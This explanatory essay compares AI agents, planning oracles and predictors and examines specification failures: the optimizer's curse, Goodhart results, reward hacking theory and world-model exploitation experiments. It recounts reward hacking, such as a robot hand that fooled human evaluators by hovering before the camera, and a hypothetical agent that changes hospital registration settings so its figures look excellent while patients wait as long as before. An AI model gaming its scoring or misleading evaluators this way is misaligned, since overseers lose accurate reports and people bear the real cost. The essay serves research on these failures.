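# Planning inside an AI agent or in a separate oracle: how the risks of specification failure differ

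## Agents that plan, modules that plan for others, and systems that only answer

In AI safety research, a specification failure occurs when a system does what someone told it to do, or what earned it a high score, but the result is not what its designer or user wanted. The stock example from before computers is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that his food did too. Planning systems are a natural place to look for such failures because a program that searches through thousands of courses of action will find some that nobody considered when writing the goal.

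Since about 2011, researchers have discussed putting the search for plans in a separate module, an oracle, as a possible remedy. The oracle would only return answers or plans, and a person or another program would act on them. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. One difficulty is that "planning" covers several components, any of which can be at fault.

### The parts of a planning system

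Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his model of a planning system in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation. As he described it, the software considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The forum thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage.

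Karnofsky also sketched, in a few lines of code, how a far more general version might work. The institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the sketch in his answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). The program turns the user's request into a function that scores outcomes. It then goes through the possible actions one at a time, predicting each action's outcome from a fixed body of data and scoring it. Finally, it reports the action with the highest score.

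That gives five parts. The *request* is what the user asks for, in words. The *evaluator*, which some authors call a "grader" or "value function", scores each candidate plan. The *world model* predicts what would follow from a plan. The *search* produces candidate plans and compares their scores. The *action* is whatever a person or system then does with the winning plan.

If M(a) is the outcome that the world model predicts for plan a, and U is the evaluator, the search looks for the plan with the largest U(M(a)). The user cares about a different function, V, of what really happens, and V appears nowhere in the program. Specification failure mostly concerns the gap between U and V, although a search can exploit a faulty M in much the same way.

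Unlike the code sketch, real planners do not go through every action. Google Maps, as Yudkowsky pointed out, does not check every route. For open-ended problems, the result depends on both the evaluator and the kinds of plan the search finds easily, so two planners with the same evaluator can return different plans.

### Three arrangements of the parts

An *agent with internal planning* runs the whole loop and then acts on its choice. A *planning oracle* runs the same loop but returns the plan for someone else to carry out. Karnofsky described both as two-step instructions. In each, the first step is to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. In the second step, the agent executes that action, while the oracle summarises the calculation for the user, reporting the action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that would also have scored well.

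A *predictor* does not search over plans. The user names a plan or a situation and the system estimates what would happen, which is M(a) without the maximising step. It can also estimate plain facts. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a system that people do not usually count as an agent because it only predicts.

These systems differ in where the search happens and in who acts, two distinctions that are easy to confuse. Combining them gives a fourth case, a system that acts without doing its own planning. This case matters because it is what remains when a designer takes the planning out of an agent.

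| Arrangement | Who searches for plans | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with internal planning | The system | The system |
| Planning oracle | The system | A person or another program |
| Predictor | The user, if anyone | The user, if anyone |
| Executor | A person or another program | The system |

An executor carries out plans that come from elsewhere, like a booking program that enters whatever timetable it receives. If a planning oracle sends its plans straight to an executor, the two together do everything that an agent with internal planning does. The search happens in a separate module, but nobody checks the plan before it takes effect. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that only produce text as arguably safer than ones that act physically, but calls the distinction fuzzy because someone could connect the text output to physical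 machinery.

### "Oracle", "tool" and "agent"

The wiki entry LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle". The paper that fixed its meaning is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI and would still be potentially dangerous. Their oracle came with further assumptions, which Kenton and colleagues list: it sits on a single physical machine, its operators can reset it, it has read-only access to background information, and it is at least as intelligent as a human. (In the theory of computation an oracle is something else again, a black box that solves a given problem instantly, and a reader's comment on GreaterWrong's *Oracle* complains about the clash.)

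The term "tool" comes from Karnofsky, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to his 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky denied that his tool was an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either agents that humans kept in a box or agents with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, but he argued that a tool has no driving goal. Yudkowsky still called the same design a "planning Oracle".

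Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then sorted advanced AI into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 15* summarises a genie as a system that carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign as one that pursues possibly long-range objectives on its own. For Bostrom, an oracle could be a tool without agent-like features or a full rational agent that can act only by answering. A participant in the following week's discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, quotes the book's definition of a tool as "A system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour." Karnofsky's tool fits this definition poorly, because its first step is a maximisation. The GreaterWrong entry instead classes oracles as a subtype of genies.

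"Agent" has an even looser meaning. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) gives both the textbook AI sense, something that acts effectively to achieve goals, and the sense in law and economics, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Chai and Railton prefer a profile of seven capacities to a single definition, and they list planning separately from autonomy. Kenton and colleagues describe "language agents" whose only actions are text. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats a question-answering system as an agent, with text as its actions, once it interacts with a persistent world.

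Whether a planning oracle counts as agentic depends on the definition. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reserves the term for systems that form and execute a sequence of actions and thereby change the state of other systems. A planning oracle executes nothing, so it does not qualify. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) requires either goal-directed control or access to an environment. Under that definition, an oracle that breaks a goal into parts, checks partial results and revises its plan is agentic even if it does not interact with anything outside itself. It is therefore more useful to know whether a system searches for plans and whether it acts than whether it is labeled agentic.

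### Two ways for a specification to fail

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." They had collected around 60 examples by then. Kenton and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a gap between the specification the designer intended and the one the designer implemented, and they count the training data and the training procedure as part of the specification.

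Specification can fail when someone interprets a request or when someone chooses how to measure whether it has been fulfilled. Failures of interpretation include *literal misinterpretation*, in which the system satisfies the words of a request in a way that the person who made it would reject. *Proxy exploitation* is a failure of measurement, in which the system gets a high score by exploiting differences between the measure and the real aim.

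DeepMind's best-known example of proxy exploitation comes from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make actions that brought high reward more likely. The designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks is hard, and the arm flipped the red block over instead. This left the bottom face on top, well off the table, so the arm received the reward without stacking anything.

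The learning algorithm had worked correctly, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

The arm need not have planned anything, either. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from the history so far. Such a rule can work without comparing possible futures, because the trial and error that turned up the loophole happened during training. So a system can exploit a proxy without internal planning, which complicates any proposal to remove the planning and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

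When nobody can write down a good reward, designers can train a system on human approval, because people can often recognise a good result that they could not define. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains with the predicted judgement as its reward. But this method can also reward the wrong behaviour, because people may approve of something that does not achieve the designers' aim. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator. Further feedback can correct such errors if somebody notices them.

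### A hospital asks for shorter waits

To compare the two failures, suppose a hospital asks a system to halve the average waiting time in its emergency department. The hospital records each wait as the time from when a patient registers to when a doctor sees them, and the average is four hours. Patients currently register when they arrive.

One plan is to register patients two hours after they arrive. The recorded average wait drops to two hours, but everybody still waits four. This is proxy exploitation, because the hospital wanted shorter waits and the plan only changes how they are recorded.

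Another plan is to turn patients away until the queue is short enough. Those who get in now see a doctor two hours after arriving, so the record is accurate and the average wait really has halved. This is literal misinterpretation, because nobody at the hospital would accept it as what they had asked for.

Turning patients away arguably exploits a proxy too, since the average wait was only ever a stand-in for good care, and the definition from Krakovna and colleagues covers both plans without distinguishing them. But the two plans need different repairs. If the hospital starts the clock at the door, late registration no longer lowers the recorded average, but turning patients away lowers it just as before. If the system instead reads the request correctly, as one for shorter waits for everyone who comes, and rules out turning anyone away, it will still favour late registration if it takes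 its waiting times from the register.

In one version of this case, an agent with internal planning receives the request and can change the registration software's settings. Its search finds late registration, which requires almost no resources and scores very well, so the agent changes the setting. The manager finds out afterwards, if at all, because the figures look excellent.

A planning oracle with the same evaluator, world model and search as the agent ranks the same plan first, and any misreading of the request is the same too. But the oracle gives the plan to the manager instead of carrying it out. If the plan is worded "register patients two hours late", she rejects it and adjusts the request, much as Karnofsky's driver who dislikes a route changes the parameters and looks at another. If it is worded "move registration to a later stage of the intake process", she may well approve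 it. Separating planning from execution lets a person review the plan before it affects patients, unless the plan goes straight to an executor, but it does not change how plans are scored.

A predictor cannot act on "halve our waiting time", because that is a request for a plan. The manager has to propose changes herself, such as two more doctors at night or a second desk for assessing new arrivals, and ask what the average wait would be under each. The predictor will not come up with late registration on its own. But it can still forecast the recorded waiting time instead of the real one, and then a proposal that happens to delay registration gets a forecast lower than the real wait. If the manager tries fifty proposals and adopts the one with the lowest forecast, she is running the search herself, with the predictor as her world model and the hospital's register as her evaluator. Forecasts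 can also influence what they predict, for instance if patients stay at home on a day with a long predicted wait.

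## How a search over plans exploits errors in its own scoring

A hospital manager who forecasts waiting times under fifty proposals and adopts the one with the lowest forecast will probably be disappointed, even if her forecasts are right on average. Suppose each forecast misses the real waiting time by a random amount, as often too high as too low. A proposal can have the lowest forecast because it shortens waits or because its forecast happened to be too low. Picking the lowest favours both proposals that work and forecasts that are too low, so the real wait will probably be longer than she forecast.

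Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In decision analysis, an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the highest. They showed that anyone who takes those estimates at face value should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even when the evaluator is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate tends to select an option whose value was overestimated.

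It is easiest to see when all the options are equally good, because then only the errors decide which one wins. With three such options, the winner's estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with thirty by about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The errors matter less when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for this in a correction to their own paper. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is only 0.07. (The original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

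### Ten plans, a thousand, a million

A planner compares far more than three options. We can model a plan's score as S = V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the evaluator's error. We assume that V and X are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The search draws n plans at random and picks the one with the highest S.

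The calculation needs the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 1.54 for n = 10, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 4.87 for n = 1,000,000. S is the sum of two standard normal variables, V and X, and has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is √2 times these values. V and X enter the sum in the same way, so each contributes half of that expected score.

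The chosen plan's expected true value and its expected overestimate are therefore each about 1.1 for ten plans, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.4 for a million.

In this example, a search over a million candidates finds a much better plan than a search over ten, though not the best one available, which is worth about 4.9. But half of the winning score is error however many plans the search compares, so the overestimate grows as the winning score rises. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, uses the same set-up for trials of charitable interventions. If a trial's measured performance is 4, Neyman expects a quality of 2 and attributes the rest to noise.

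Error makes up half of the winning score in this example because V and X have the same standard deviation. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the true values, error would make up four fifths of the winning score.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are also rare under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, but their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger. If an evaluator usually judges plans sensibly but occasionally has a large loophole, its errors are closer to heavy-tailed than to normal.

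Suppose the true values stay as they were, but each error is now P − 1.5, where P is a random number that is never below 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. The errors still average zero, and their standard deviation is slightly smaller than before, 0.87 instead of 1. But about one error in a thousand is larger than 8.5, which a standard normal variable would practically never reach.

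| Plans compared | Best true value on offer | True value of chosen plan, normal errors | Overestimate, normal errors | True value of chosen plan, heavy-tailed errors | Overestimate, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.04 | 134 |

The kind of error the evaluator makes hardly matters when the search considers only ten plans. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, a search over a thousand plans returns a worse plan than a search over ten, and a search over a million returns a plan that has an enormous score but is only about as good as one picked at random.

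A plan's score is its true value plus an error, and a search finds high scores that arise in whichever way is most likely. If the errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 than from an ordinary plan with an error of 10, so high-scoring plans have some of each. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a high score is much more likely to come from one huge error on an ordinary plan than from any combination that includes an excellent plan.

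In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results. They model the search as keeping only plans that score above a threshold t, and study how the expected true value of those plans changes as t rises. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the expected true value falls back to that of an average plan. If the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

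Keeping a system close to its ordinary behaviour does not always prevent the problem. When developers train chatbots on human approval, they commonly subtract a penalty for how far the trained system's outputs drift from those of the original system. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Kwa and colleagues show that this is not enough if the scores are heavy-tailed. For any score, however high, and any penalty, however small, some policy reaches that score while incurring less than that penalty. The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with a gigantic score. Such outputs are not very rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, so making them slightly more common adds little to the penalty.

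There is little empirical evidence about how heavy the tails of real evaluators are. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous, and a targeted search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but they are small by current standards, and the test measured scores instead of errors.

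I would worry more about the independence assumption, which both halves of the table share.

Late registration scores high because it changes the register, and a hospital that puts its effort into the register has less left for patients. When errors and true values are linked in this way, the chosen plan can be worse than a random one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a setting where the error averages zero whatever the true value is, yet pushing the measure further drives the expected true value towards minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. In one family of its cases, large errors go with low true values, and the true value falls to its minimum as the measure reaches its maximum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what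 the independent case would suggest.

### Discounting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how good options of this kind usually are, and uses each estimate as noisy evidence to calculate the option's expected true value. The analyst then ranks the options by that value. In the normal example, this means multiplying every score by one half, which is the variance of V divided by the variance of S. The winner's corrected score is then right on average.

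But halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the planner picks the same plan. The correction changes the choice only if it discounts some plans more than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and a novel plan scores 4 with an error variance of 3. With a prior variance of 1, the corrected scores are 1.5 and 1, so the planner picks the familiar plan.

The correction can have a much larger effect when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, the expected true value is about 1.4 for a plan that scores 2.5, but only about 0.3 for a plan that scores 12. A planner that accounted for this would skip the highest-scoring plans and choose one with a moderately high score.

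The prior is hard to know. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the whole batch of options. But nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of their spread is error. True values with a variance of 1.9 and errors with a variance of 0.1 would produce the same distribution of scores as the example in which both variances are 1. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to find out how at least some of the plans turn out, or know the size of the errors from another source.

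Companies that run online experiments can estimate roughly how noisy a result is from the number of users in the trial. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correction of this type reduced bias in evaluations at Meta, and in simulations that substantially violated its assumptions. A designer cannot, however, use a sample size to estimate how much an evaluator's score omits.

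*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three aims a decision-maker might have, one of which is to minimise regret about the choice itself, and finds that the best correction depends on the aim. A correction can make the estimate of the winner's value more accurate without leading to a better choice. If the prior is wrong about some unusual kind of plan, a search that maximises the corrected score will still tend to find plans of that kind.

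### A wrong score or a wrong prediction

So far X has stood for a single error, but a planner's score, U(M(a)), can be wrong because of an error in either the world model M or the evaluator U.

Late registration is an evaluator error, because the world model correctly predicts the recorded wait but the evaluator scores it as if it were the real wait. A world-model error would occur if the planner recommended a second assessment desk and predicted a two-hour wait because its model omitted the nurses who would have to leave other work to staff the desk. If the hospital opened the desk, even the recorded wait would stay at four hours.

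The search favours plans that its calculation overrates, whether the error is in the world model or the evaluator. When a plan exploits the world model, the outcome scores lower than predicted on the planner's own measure, so anyone who checks the register can see that something went wrong. When a plan exploits the evaluator, the register shows a success. Only the evaluator case is proxy exploitation in the strict sense.

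### Hackable rewards

The optimizer's curse concerns averages. A stricter question is whether a proxy can be safe to optimise at all, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a precise form. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total it earns under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

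J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are unhackable if no switch from one policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and the kitchen not at all, is unhackable. It never ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two, although it sometimes ranks them equal. So leaving something out of a reward can be harmless, but it is hard to tell when. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, even a proxy that rewards all three equally is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning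 the kitchen alone.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, which roughly means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. If policies are points on a map, each reward function is a slope across it, and unless the two slopes run in the same direction, some path goes uphill on one and downhill on the other.

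Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because that set still contains an open subset. But if we consider only a finite list of policies, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, not constant, and not just a copy of the true ranking, under a small extra condition that a later paper supplied. The proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, so a designer who could follow it would have little need for a proxy.

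The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They don't show how likely a search is to find a bad pair, or how much the true reward drops if it does. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find.

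### Exploitable world models and the safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the same question for predictions. It holds the reward fixed and compares two transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. T describes reality, and T′ is the planner's world model. The pair is *exploitable*, relative to a task and a set of policies, if two policies in the set rank in opposite orders under T and T′.

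The proof about rewards doesn't carry over directly, because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. But the value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, which makes it smooth enough for a version of the uphill-and-downhill argument. On any set of policies that contains an open subset, every pair of transition models is therefore exploitable unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

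The paper gives a counterexample showing that, in the finite case, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward do not guarantee an unexploitable world model. It also shows that every case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking, in which the predictions are right and the reward is wrong, but that some cases of reward hacking have no matching case of model exploitation.

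A reversed ranking may be tiny, though, and nobody minds if a planner picks the second-best plan by a hair. The paper therefore defines a weaker condition, *ε-exploitability*, under which the two models must disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in each direction. This version comes with a guarantee. Let rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event at the next step, in the worst state and for the worst action. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is then roughly how many steps ahead the planner looks. No pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

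H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

This is the *safe horizon*. For a world model with δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, it is 11 steps. A safe horizon of 21 steps at the same tolerance requires a model four times as accurate. The paper's rule of thumb is that planning is safe for horizons shorter than √(ε/δ).

Solving the formula for ε shows that the guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the models can disagree by at most about 0.8 out of a possible total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100, they can disagree by up to about 50 out of 100. The formula is tight, so some pairs of models do disagree by that much, but most may disagree by much less.

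However, δ is a worst case over all states and actions. A learned model can be very accurate on average but badly wrong in situations its training data did not cover, and a search can select plans that lead to those situations. A designer who has measured only average accuracy therefore does not know the safe horizon.

### Planners that searched too long

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested how often this happens in practice, using three world models released by other researchers (DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM). These are *latent* world models, which predict an image encoder's numerical summary of future camera frames instead of the frames themselves. The planner gets a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it.

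Tian and colleagues' main planner used the cross-entropy method. In each round it sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and centred the next round's samples on those. The standard search ran for 30 rounds and returned a plan of 25 actions. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in a simulator after every round to see whether more search improved the plan.

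On a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, the planner's plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even as the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved.

They measured this last figure for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. These seven included all three world models and both planning methods. In the other six, the final plan failed on at most 8% of such problems, and in two of those it failed on none. DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method lost half of its solved problems on the Wall task but none on PushT or PointMaze. Long searches are evidently not always harmful, and whether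 they harm a given planner can depend on the task.

On Wall, the researchers traced the problem to an error in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the camera frames but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the losses fell from 52% to 5%. The study's most striking numbers therefore come from a data error, but the model's ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed it before the planner exploited it. Plans can also fail without extreme actions. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, nearly all the actions stayed within the range of the training data, and the final plans still failed on 16% of the problems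 solved earlier.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. On Wall, 85% carried over after 10 rounds of search and 44% after 20. The rest was model error, and its share grew as the search went on, whereas in the normal example it was always half of the score.

The world model's predictions were little help in telling failing plans from working ones. The researchers scored plans by predicted cost, by how unfamiliar the predicted end looked compared with the training data, and by several other measures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and no score based on the predictions got above 0.63. This makes sense, because the search kept only plans whose predictions end near the goal, so even a plan that fails in the simulator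 is predicted to succeed.

Their repair uses information that the search had not been optimising. They trained a small network to estimate the movement between two consecutive states. The world models predict one state for every five actions, so the network recovers only the sum of the five. The planner applies the network to its own predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimates, such as a plan with a huge movement where the predicted states show a modest one. With this check, success rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and planning took at most 3.1% longer.

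The check brought no significant gain for the six combinations that had lost few problems. It also did not remove the search's tendency to exploit scoring errors. When the repaired planner searched for 60 rounds instead of 30 on Wall, its success fell from 0.76 to 0.65, as one would expect if the longer search had started to find plans that the check also misjudges. On Cube, success rose slightly with the longer search, to 0.82.

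Tasks like these are good for studying search because the simulator shows at once whether a plan works, so researchers can count every plan that looked good and failed. Researchers can show that a search exploits a learned model, how fast, and under what conditions. The tasks are a much weaker guide to agents that plan a hospital's work or write software. The plans have 25 steps, the goal is a picture that leaves little room for misinterpretation, and no sequence of movements can alter how the simulator counts successes. The failures come mainly from wrong predictions, so the experiments provide little evidence about wrong evaluators. Many general agents also consider a few plans written in ordinary language instead of thousands of random sequences, which may leave them less exposed to this effect, or exposed in different places. Tian and colleagues expect the same behaviour wherever a planner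 optimises against a learned model, including a learned reward model, but they did not test that.

If a system picks the highest-scored of many plans, the overestimate is already there when the search ends, before anyone has acted. A planning oracle therefore has the same problem as an agent that carries out its own plans. The planners in the Wall experiment could have printed their 25 actions for somebody else to carry out, and the agent would still have ended up on the wrong side of the wall. This argument applies only to systems that choose plans this way. Some researchers dispute whether an agent that plans for itself has to aim at its evaluator's score at all, and training can produce exploits without any planning, as with the robot arm and the Lego block.

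## Whether an agent must exploit its own values when it plans

An agent that plans for itself may end up working against its own evaluator. The argument for this assumes that the evaluator overrates some plans, that the planner looks for the plan with the highest score, and that the search is wide enough to reach the overrated plans. If all three assumptions hold, the agent will tend to pick a plan that its designers would reject, and a better planner makes this more likely.

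Almost everyone agrees that evaluators have errors, but there is disagreement about whether a capable agent must optimize its evaluator's score, which would lead its search toward plans that exploit those errors. The question also matters for separate planners, because a module that receives only a score can optimize only that score.

### The planner as the adversary

A system is *adversarially robust* if it keeps working when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. A public chatbot needs this property because some users try to make it misbehave. In a forum debate, one participant asked why an AI agent's values should need it too. The participant argued that if the agent is trying to break its safeguards, its designers have already made a serious mistake elsewhere.

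A commenter answered that the attack comes from the agent's planner, and described an agent with three neural networks: a world model, an action network that suggests promising actions, and a value network that estimates how good a predicted situation is. The agent chooses its next action by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the branches that have looked best so far.

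Suppose the value network greatly overrates one unusual situation. When the search first reaches a branch that leads there, the high estimate makes it explore that branch more. Unless the extra searching lowers the estimate, the agent takes the action that leads to that situation. No part of the agent has to be hostile for this to happen. Another commenter compared this to players of a tabletop game who discover that the game master's home-made alchemy rules let them turn bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion into an explosion that kills every enemy. The players ruin the planned battles without having anything against the game master.

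Most of the debate concerned an agent whose designers want it to make diamonds. Its value function also gives full marks to an imaginary kind of fake diamond, which the commenters called "Liemonds". Liemonds take far fewer resources to make, so the agent can produce far more of them. An agent that searches for the highest possible score will therefore make Liemonds.

### The evaluation-child and the value-child

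In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner and Garrett Baker accept that many proposed AI designs have this problem, but they blame the designs. They explain why with a story about a mother whose son is neglecting school.

In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. He keeps a mental model of her judgement and picks the plan the model rates highest. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. He discards any plan he predicts would involve slacking.

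At first, both children do their homework. But the evaluation-child gradually learns more about his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym, and he spends more time there. Once he is much smarter, he finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The value-child has no reason to scribble the symbols, because they don't involve any work.

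Turner and Baker call the evaluation-child's way of choosing *grader-optimization*. He looks for the plan p with the largest Grader(p). Readers took the term to cover any planning that involves scores, so a note added in December 2022 narrowed it to cases where the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent optimises. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

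The evaluation-child exploits the rule by which his model rates plans, without interfering with his mother or her actual opinions. An agent could likewise exploit a rule like "how highly would Einstein rate this plan?", even though Einstein is dead. Grader-optimization concerns how the finished agent chooses, not how its designers trained it. Turner stresses in a follow-up, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), that designers can grade an agent's behaviour throughout training without the agent coming to care about grades.

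Turner and Baker expect a superintelligent grader-optimizer to exploit its grader even if its task is as simple as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, as long as it can search a large space of real-world plans. They take this as a sign that the design is at fault, because a difficulty with specifying human values should disappear when the goal is simple.

One reader objected that this claim is too broad. A grader could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else, and the agent would do that. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to say that nobody knows how to build an agent that searches over all real-world plans and picks one that its designers wanted but could not have specified themselves.

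Turner and Baker also consider several repairs. Designers might make the grader more capable along with the planner. This assumes that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, which may not be true of plans built to fool the grader. Designers might instead have the agent accept any plan above some threshold, but many bad plans could pass too. Or they might have it draw at random from the top few per cent of some ordinary collection of plans, a method known as quantilizing. This works only if the top plans in the collection are good, and Turner and Baker doubt that they would be if the collection gave every possible plan the same weight.

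Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, and neither essay includes an experiment.

### An agent that chooses how to plan

The important question for the argument against internal planning is whether the value-child is a realistic kind of agent. Turner describes the child's first morning at school, when his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. The child predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in his maths class, and asks himself why he expects this. Using his world model, he traces the daydreaming to the conversation, so he looks for a way to leave it, asks one of the boys about a homework problem, and walks off. He has predicted consequences, found a cause and made a plan to avoid it, without searching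 for the plan that he would rate most highly.

An agent like this can also think about its own planning. A commenter pointed out that a simple search program predicts what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it picked its plans by method Y. An agent that made the second prediction would realise that a search through every conceivable plan is likely to end with one it wrongly rates highly. If it wants diamonds, that is a good reason not to search that way. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, the third essay in the series, concludes more generally that values help decide which plans the agent considers next, so they don't have to hold up against a search for plans that exploit them.

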